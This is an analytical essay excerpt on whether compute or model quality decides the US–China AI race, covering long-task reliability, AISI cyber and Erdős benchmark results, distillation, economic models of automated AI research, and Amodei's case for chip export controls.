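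Long tasks magnify small differences in quality. If one mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right with probability *s* completes *n* steps with probability *s* to the power *n*. On a 700-step task, a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step finishes in about half of its attempts, so four attempts give it a 90% chance of finishing at least once. A model that is right 99% of the time finishes less than once in a thousand attempts and needs about 2,600 for the same chance. A tenfold advantage in chips would be far too small to cover the extra attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can produce very large gains in task length.

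Real models notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too harsh. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant risk of failing for every minute the task would take a person. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The research group METR had found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes that conclusion but argues that such data can't settle the matter, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Researchers would have to run the same task many times. The risk might instead rise, because early errors carry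 forward and leave an agent with fewer ways to recover, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by checking each step before the model continues. The 99% model then repeats about one step in a hundred, so it finishes the task in barely more steps than the better model. Many copies of a weaker model can therefore handle long tasks if each step can be checked reliably and with little effort, but they do badly when mistakes stay hidden until the end.

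### The 32-step network exercise

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack and never finished. Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show what these models could do against a well-defended one.

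More runs of Opus 4.6 might have produced a success. It failed all ten attempts, but even a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If its true success rate was 1%, it would need 230 attempts for a 90% chance of finishing at least once, while a model with a 30% success rate would need seven. If each attempt uses the same amount of compute, the weaker model needs 33 times as much in total, which is more than a tenfold advantage in chips would provide.

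AISI measured the effects of both compute and model quality across seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6. Eighteen months of model improvements therefore raised performance much more than a tenfold increase in inference did.

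But better models usually take more compute to build. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group, examines benchmark scores across inference budgets. It argues that extra inference has diminishing returns and that training compute still limits what a model can do. If that is right, results like AISI's support the first version of the compute claim, in which chips matter because they produce better models.

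The best model also needs a lot of inference to perform at its best. No model finished the exercise with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On a separate set of narrower hacking tasks, AISI estimated how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models, and older models gained less. A better model therefore makes each chip more valuable, and a country with the best model but few chips would have to ration the long tasks for which that model is most useful.

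### The Erdős problems

Repeated attempts work best in mathematics, because a computer can reliably check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Epoch AI used this kind of checking in a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

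GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Claude Fable solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI initially calculated Astra's costs at about half the real price, so it later excluded a third solution that had cost $405. The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a valid argument but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean.

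Astra solved both problems repeatedly, which matters because a single success on each would be weak evidence of a difference in quality. Counting every attempt, it solved one problem six times out of six and the other four times out of four. These counts include further attempts that *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes as less systematic. The other models failed in all eight of their combined attempts at the two problems.

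Astra was clearly better at these problems, but the test doesn't show that many copies of a weaker model would have failed. If the other models each had a 20% chance of success per attempt, all eight of their attempts would fail about one time in six. Repeating the test many times with GPT-5.6 Sol would show whether more attempts could make up the difference, but Epoch AI reports repeated attempts only for Astra.

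More attempts helped Astra itself, but at a steep price. The benchmark run solved two of the 68 problems and cost about $20,000. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once and the cost was over $220,000, about eleven times the spending for two and a half times as many solutions. Astra solved two of the three additional problems in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt would probably have missed them.

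Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. That is about three attempts per problem, too few to tell whether its chance of solving any one of them is zero or 1% per attempt. More attempts would not help if the chance is zero, but if it is 1%, 230 attempts would give Astra about a 90% chance of solving a given problem. At $300 each, those attempts would cost $69,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

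Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI developers had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI doesn't list how much compute OpenAI used, so it is unclear whether these solutions resulted from a better model or more attempts.

The first model to solve a problem may not be the only one that can. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open problem that two users first solved with GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4, and all three solved it at least some of the time. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Fedasiuk's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had reproduced one of Astra's results. Part of Astra's advantage there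 was that someone had asked it the right question first. However, knowing that a problem has a solution makes it easier to solve, so a later model may benefit even without seeing the proof.

### Which advantage a rival can copy

Even if some tasks need the best model, a country has an advantage in them only while its rivals lack an equally good one. Rivals can learn from papers and new hires, download open-weight models, or steal a closed model's files. Astral Codex Ten argues that most advances by one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, and that clever methods therefore do little to change the balance between them.

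Distillation is another way to copy a stronger model. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The weaker model doesn't have to learn by trial and error what the stronger one has already learned.

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it reported that a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained on R1's outputs solved 73% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, that model solved 47%.

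American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect their records. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models.

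Copying on this scale takes little compute. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of China's official token use on a single day in March 2026. The American company's chips generate the answers, so a chip shortage in China does little to stop a Chinese developer from collecting them. The developer still needs chips to train its own model, and by the time it finishes, the American company may have a better one.

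Developers can slow distillation by withholding their best models, since rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use. OpenAI's October proofs came from a model it had not released, so other companies could study the proofs but not query the model. If rivals need four months to match a model after its release, and the developer keeps it private for six months first, the lag could grow to ten months. That estimate is probably too high, because rivals continue their own research and can still hire people who know how the model works.

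A company that withholds its best model gives up sales that could pay for more chips, and strict security can slow research. The AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if their employers isolated them on a secure base and took away their phones, so it doubts that even a determined government could stop leaks entirely by 2027 or 2028.

Chips are harder to share than models because only one party can use a chip at a time. Copying a model leaves the original with its owner, but smuggling a chip into China reduces the supply elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten compares selling advanced chips to China with selling Saturn V rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race, because the seller can no longer use the rockets it sells. The comparison holds as long as chips are scarce. If manufacturers could make more, a sale to China would add to Chinese compute without reducing anyone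 else's.

A lead in quality can be valuable even if it lasts only a few months. A company that uses its model to discover a new drug first can patent the drug and keep the patent after rivals have copied the model. To keep its lead in quality, the company has to train better models faster than rivals can copy them, so it still needs chips.

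## Whether compute decides the pace of AI-automated research

AI companies find better training methods by testing ideas, and AI systems do a growing part of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change at one company, whose staff wrote their own code until 2023 and now have agents that can write entire files. If AI systems take over most of the research, a country with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Its models should then improve faster and become better researchers, so an early lead might keep growing.

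### Where research compute goes

Human researchers need chips only for their experiments, but AI researchers also need them to run inference whenever they read, plan or write code.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development (R&D), which includes training, and the other half for inference for users. The R&D share was higher in 2024. Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on R&D ($4.1 billion) and 40% on inference ($2.7 billion), according to press figures collected by Epoch AI. If OpenAI still split its chips evenly at the end of 2025, it had about 870,000 H100e for R&D, or four-fifths as much compute as all Chinese firms legally owned.

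Less than half of this R&D compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
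| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, model-generated training data, and unreleased models. The shares in the last column are estimates, because Denain and Wu had to assume an hourly price for chips and a rate at which the chips did useful work. They could only place the cost of one MiniMax video model between $5 million and $51 million. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

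OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, though the gap with ByteDance and Alibaba is probably smaller.

AI agents still seem to use only a small part of the R&D compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start. According to an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February and about $600 a day in late August. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range that Denain and Wu used, $600 rents 8 to 17 H100s around the clock. If 3,000 researchers each spent that much, their agents would need 3–6% of the 870,000 H100e. This estimate is rough because some researchers may spend far more than the median.

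### How compute and labour combine

Economists model research as a kind of production, with compute and labour as the inputs and better algorithms as the output. In the model that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI companies, algorithms improve at this speed:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms so far, *F* is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts.

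Research input depends on compute and labour:

F = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, good researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. If σ is below 1, every idea eventually needs a test that requires a lot of compute. If σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to compute^γ × labour^(1 − γ).

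The difference becomes very large when AI makes research labour plentiful. The table shows how much research input grows as labour grows, with compute held fixed and the two given equal weight.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | about 250,000 times |

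At an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, no number of AI researchers can more than double research input, so a country that wants faster progress has to get more chips. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at an ever-increasing rate on a fixed stock of chips, would then require φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because it would mean that even a fixed team of humans could produce explosive progress. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ and λ add up to more than 1, which they consider possible.

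### What company spending reveals about substitution

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more compute per employee when salaries rise relative to the price of compute. On this basis, they put σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

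When they then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that each company could run, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

The same history produced both results, depending on whether compute is measured in calculations or in near-frontier experiments. Calculations became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. But frontier models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a salary, and companies still spent a growing share on those experiments, as they would if people couldn't replace them.

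The data are too weak to favor either calculation over the other. There are only 27 annual observations. The companies also didn't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute that year as on final training runs. The two studies may define research differently, and a wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant. But the assumption also holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second calculation is supposed to track.

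The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range where compute is a bottleneck. They nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

Whether compute decides the pace of AI-automated research depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model, but researchers already make useful predictions from very small runs and may get better at it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of AI labour replacing human researchers, does not address this question.

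*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking research managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be cheaper than running large trials.

### What a fivefold compute advantage is worth

The AI Futures Project assumes that compute is a serious bottleneck but not an absolute one. In its model, 1,000 times as much research labour speeds up progress only 25 times if compute stays the same. If research input is labour and compute each raised to a power and multiplied together, labour has an exponent of ln(25) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 0.47. Compute then has an exponent of 0.53, provided that doubling both labour and compute doubles research input. A fivefold compute advantage with equal numbers of human researchers gives 5^0.53, or about 2.4 times the research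 input.

Company budgets offer another way to estimate the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its money efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which would put labour's share at a seventh.

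| Basis for the estimate | Labour exponent | Value of 5 times the compute | Value of 4 times the talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the talent, 25 times the speed | 0.47 | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Salaries are a third of development costs | 0.33 | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| OpenAI's total spending | 0.14 | 4.0 times | 1.2 times |

The last row probably understates the importance of researchers, because OpenAI's spending on compute includes the chips that serve its users.

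By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, four times the research talent would be worth a factor of 1.9, which would cancel most of the 2.4 that a fivefold compute advantage provides. This weakens the group's argument that a hypothetical Chinese lead, with two to four times as much research talent as the United States, "barely even registers" next to a thousandfold increase from AI.

Once AI does the research, a country with five times the chips can run five times as many experiments and five times as many AI researchers, so it has five times the research input. This result doesn't depend on the exponents or on σ, because both inputs grow in the same proportion. Automation could therefore raise the country's advantage in research input from 2.4 times to 5 times with the same chips.

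However, progress may not be five times as fast. If λ is 0.5 because AI researchers duplicate much of each other's work, five times the input produces only about 2.2 times the speed. The compute gap between the leading projects may also be smaller than the fivefold gap between their countries.

The calculation also assumes that both sides have equally good AI researchers. If the follower's algorithms are half as efficient, it can run only half as many researchers on each chip. The leader's advantage then grows from 5 to about 6.9, using the AI Futures Project's exponent.

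The 25-fold figure is largely guesswork. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate it for an imagined company whose AIs match the best human researcher, outnumber its human staff 30 to 1 and work 30 times as fast. They based it mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations, and later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

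Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI that can only write code would make coding about 100 times faster but progress only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

The same forecast gives great weight to model quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise their estimate of the speed of progress from 25 times to 250 times if the AI researchers are vastly better than the best human, with the same minimum numbers and speed and no increase in training compute. On those figures, the better researchers are worth more than a fivefold compute advantage. The discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* on the forum LessWrong includes an even stronger claim, that much better judgment about what to test and perfect execution could make a fixed amount of experimental compute over 100 times more useful. If so, a country with fewer chips could win the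 research race with a better model, though it would have to train that model first.

### Whether an early lead would compound

For a lead in AI research to feed on itself, each improvement has to speed up the next one by enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress gets faster even if the supply of chips and human researchers stops growing. Their condition is:

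return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, based on the historical relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%.

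The best estimate of the actual productivity gain is about 9% per ECI point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Researchers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

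Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% a point over the same 16 points. Research also speeds up less than the tasks AI helps people with, because research needs compute as well.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Today's gain may also be higher than the average since early 2025. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

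Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, are more inclined to expect an acceleration once AI does all the research. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. After full automation, any value above 1 means growth in the AI workforce outpaces diminishing returns. If the return stayed that high and no other obstacle arose, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. The economist Parker Whitfill also co-wrote the studies behind the estimates of substitution, feedback and returns, so the estimates are not independent of one another.

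Anthropic says the share of its AI R&D that Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Yet it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. These findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the research would go only about 35% faster. Claude also helps people with the rest of the work, so the true effect could be larger, but the remaining human work can limit the overall pace for a long time.

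Even a strong feedback loop would not necessarily make the follower's lag longer. Suppose the follower has a fifth of the leader's compute, both quadruple their compute every year, and the follower learns nothing from the leader. The follower then has the compute that the leader had 14 months ago, and it repeats the leader's progress 14 months late. If the leader's progress accelerates, the follower's accelerates in the same way 14 months later, so the lag stays the same length. But the lag would matter more. At ten times today's speed, 14 months would contain almost 12 years of progress at the current rate, and the leader could do a great deal with its models before the follower had anything comparable.

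The lag does lengthen if the follower's chip supply grows more slowly than the leader's, and money could cause that even without automated researchers. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to train the next model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute was expected in press reports to double from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next. In this case, the lead in quality came first and the compute followed. Cunningham and colleagues caution that investors finance more of AI developers' spending than customers do, and that investors may stop paying.

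### What a follower gains from the leader's work

Rivals copy each other's methods, so it is unrealistic to assume that a follower learns nothing. If better algorithms triple the effectiveness of compute every year and the follower gets each improvement immediately, a fivefold compute disadvantage puts it about eight months behind instead of 14. Faster research by the leader then helps the follower too, so a lead can compound only to the extent that the leader keeps its discoveries to itself.

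The follower also doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken about 16 hours of human work, and contributors said that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work, as The Decoder reports. If 16 hours was typical throughout, the whole speedup took around 5,600 hours, but anyone can now copy the final code in minutes.

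In principle, the savings for a large developer are just as great. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a rival that knew exactly what worked could have reproduced them for about a tenth of the total. For that rival, having a tenth of OpenAI's research compute would hardly have mattered.

In practice, Chinese developers save much less compute by copying. MiniMax used 77% of its R&D compute on work other than final training runs, and Z.ai used 88%, whereas a company that copies successfully should use most of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's share for final runs was higher than OpenAI's, as we would expect if copying saves compute, but Z.ai's was about the same. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion. A follower may have to repeat many experiments because it knows that a method works but not how to make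 it work.

Epoch AI doubts that copying a rival's methods makes up for a tenfold compute gap. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep making progress meanwhile.

Diminishing returns also favour the follower, because the leader has to look for improvements that nobody has found yet. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and says that agents have so far mostly taken the low-hanging fruit. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the models made only small contributions. A leader that automates its research may therefore get a burst of easy gains and then slow down.

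Such a burst can also end because AI improves only one part of a process. If two steps each use half of the compute and AI improves one until it needs almost none, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until someone improves the other step. A follower that had learned how the leader made the improvement would have time to catch up during the pause.

Some discoveries are worth more to a developer with more chips, even when everyone knows about them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have raised the value of compute about 1.5-fold a year for small initial training runs and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. After three years at those rates, the same published methods would multiply the value of a small developer's compute by 3.4 and a large developer's by almost 16. The largest Chinese training runs are much closer in size to frontier runs than to small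 ones, so the disadvantage for Chinese developers is probably modest today. It would grow if American training runs pulled further ahead, and copying American methods would then help Chinese developers less.

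## Whether export controls decide between a unipolar and a bipolar world

In January 2025, Amodei described two worlds that might exist by 2027: a unipolar one, in which only the United States and its allies have AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, and a bipolar one, in which China has it too. He called well-enforced export controls the most important determinant of which world we get. His case depends on the possibility that AI will begin to speed up its own development, since a lead of a year or two could then matter enormously.

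Parts of Amodei's argument have held up well. American companies got the chips he expected, but China as a whole had about two million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly the number he hoped the controls would deny it. When Washington allowed more sales in 2026, Beijing restricted the imports. By then Amodei was mostly describing the controls as a way to lengthen America's lead, a weaker claim than saying they decide whether China gets powerful AI at all.

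### Amodei's argument in five steps

Amodei reasoned as follows:

1. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will definitely have that many chips.
3. China's own chips won't be competitive any time soon, so China will have to get its millions from abroad.
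4. Only well-enforced export controls can prevent this.
5. If the controls work, the United States and its allies will have such AI to themselves, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, they may be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

For the third step he relied on *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article he had just written with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official. They argued that Huawei's chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and that China seemed to be struggling to meet even its own demand for chips.

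Amodei feared a bipolar world because he thought China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses of AI, even if the two countries had equally good AI. He thought this, combined with China's large industrial base, might give it a commanding lead in everything.

The conclusion follows only if the AI requires more chips than China can get under the controls but fewer than it could get without them. Below that range, China will build the AI anyway, and above it, lifting the controls would make no difference. Amodei gave no calculation for his "millions", so readers can't tell from the essay whether the number falls in that range.

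### American companies got the chips, but the AI is not here yet

In December 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were each using the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, so it probably passed two million within weeks.

The AI itself had not clearly arrived by mid-2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei expected it if scaling laws held for another year or two, or between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A month earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had said that the company expected "transformative" AI by 2028. The original forecast of 2026–2027 could still come true. Amodei had also allowed for a later date, telling ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the critical period would come in 2026, 2027 or, at the latest, 2030.

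These dates make it harder to know what Amodei's "millions" of chips are for. Three American companies already had more than a million H100e each, and none had built the AI he described. A single training run takes far fewer chips, perhaps 160,000 H100s even for Grok 4. Nobody was close to the threshold if Amodei meant the chips in one training run, but the leading American companies were about to cross it if he meant all the chips a company uses for research, training and customers.

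### Whether China got its millions

China had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 if we count smuggled chips, and between 2.3 and 2.8 million if we add rented ones. So China as a country arguably had its "millions", but no known Chinese laboratory had one million. DeepSeek probably had fewer than 200,000.

In his essay, Amodei asks whether individual US companies will have millions of chips, but for China he asks about the country as a whole. If one organisation has to control all the chips, China's national total matters only if the government pools them, and there was little sign of that in 2026. If the national total is enough, China already had millions of chips before the period Amodei was writing about began.

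Renting also allows China to pass a threshold without importing chips. In February 2025 Amodei was less concerned about rented chips than owned ones, because the US government can cut off access to rented chips at once, whereas a company that owns its chips can keep training new models. But a company that rents chips keeps any model it has already trained on them. By May 2026 Anthropic had listed foreign data centres among the loopholes to close, and cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

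### Why a relative share can't settle the argument

Whether a world is unipolar in Amodei's sense depends on whether China has enough chips to build the AI, which is an absolute threshold rather than a relative share. If the United States has ten times as many chips as China, China may still have enough. The ratio can even grow while China crosses the threshold, because both countries keep buying chips.

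Yet defenders of the controls usually cite relative figures. Anthropic's *2028* cites an estimate that America will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens the controls, and another that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same percentages. They rest on deliberately high assumptions about Huawei's output, 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even if each chip were worth only half an H100, the 2027 output alone would equal 2 million H100s. Huawei could therefore fall further behind Nvidia and still supply China with "millions of chips".

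Relative compute shares do matter for the last step of the argument. If AI speeds up AI research, a follower whose chip supply grows more slowly than the leader's will fall further behind. But this argument concerns the length of a lead, and it applies even if both countries have the AI.

The threshold will probably also fall over time. If algorithms improve fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, AI that takes 4 million chips in 2027 would take 1 million in 2028 and 250,000 in 2029. A country that has too few chips at first could therefore build the same AI later without buying more.

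The length of a unipolar period depends on how far short the follower is when the leader succeeds. The Institute for Progress's estimates for 2026 and 2027, taken together with ChinaTalk's for 2025, imply that China's compute grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the delays would be:

| Chips the follower has when the leader succeeds | Delay if the requirement stays fixed | Delay if the requirement falls fourfold a year |
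|---|---|---|
| Half of what it needs | 14 months | 4 months |
| A fifth | 33 months | 10 months |
| A tenth | 47 months | 14 months |

The last column assumes that the follower learns about each improvement immediately. If American companies kept their methods secret, the delay would be closer to the middle column.

On the faster schedule, a Chinese developer with a tenth of OpenAI's chips would reach the same level 14 months later. A national project with a third to a half as many chips as the leading American one would be four to seven months behind. Amodei said that the unipolar world might be temporary. By his estimate of progress, it would probably last about a year, so its importance depends almost entirely on what the leader could do in that time.

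### What the controls changed by the end of 2025

McGuire gives two figures that allow a rough estimate of how many chips China would have bought without export controls. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If China had kept buying that share of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide, it would have had 4 to 5 million by the end of 2025.

However, Chinese companies might not have kept up with the American spending boom. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. At that ratio, Chinese firms would have bought about an eighth of the world's chips, or 2.5 million H100e. McGuire attributes the low spending mainly to the shortage of chips, so without the controls it would have been higher. But Chinese AI companies also earn far less than American ones, which would have limited their spending anyway.

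By these estimates, China could have had between 2.5 and 5 million H100e without the controls, compared with the 2.3 to 2.8 million it could use with them. The controls may have cut its compute in half or hardly reduced it. Cutting it in half would delay China by 4 to 14 months, according to the table above.

The total also leaves out the higher prices Chinese firms paid and the difficulty of using different kinds of chips together. Without the controls, a company such as ByteDance could have built a single large cluster of Nvidia's best chips in China.

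### The Supermicro case and the limits of smuggling

Amodei was confident that the controls could work at scale because large flows of goods attract attention. He wrote that people can hide $1 billion of economic activity but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He also thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

He saw some support for this in DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips. Only about 10,000 were H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The others were H800s, most of which Nvidia had probably shipped before the 2023 ban, and H20s, which were still legal. He argued that if smuggling were easy, DeepSeek would have had only H100s.

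The Supermicro indictment is a harder test of Amodei's view, because prosecutors say the defendants diverted $2.5 billion of servers, well above the amount he thought people could hide. They explicitly trace $510 million of those servers to China, all of which arrived in just two months, April and May 2025. They also say the company that bought the servers couldn't have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI infers from this that at least half of the hardware got there. Investigators found the scheme, as Amodei would have expected, but only after the chips had gone. The public charges also came long after the government put a hold on shipments to the buyer.

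Total smuggling was larger still. The Supermicro figures imply a price of about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $12 billion, with a range of $5 billion to $28 billion. Publicly alleged cases would account for about $5 billion of that, leaving roughly $7 billion hidden. The total is probably above the $10 billion that Amodei thought hard to hide, although many separate groups moved the chips over two years.

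His claim about a million chips was more accurate, though Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips and only the top of its range exceeds a million. Smugglers seem to have brought in about as much compute as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, but only a bit more than a third of what OpenAI had.

Amodei's claim was about "well-enforced" controls, and Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told Congress that their success would depend on closing the loopholes. This makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who believes it can blame each Chinese success on poor enforcement. Enforcement also carries risks for the United States, because China can respond to tighter controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To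 Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

### What happened when Washington allowed H200 sales

The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China tested whether American export controls are the only thing keeping millions of chips out of the country.

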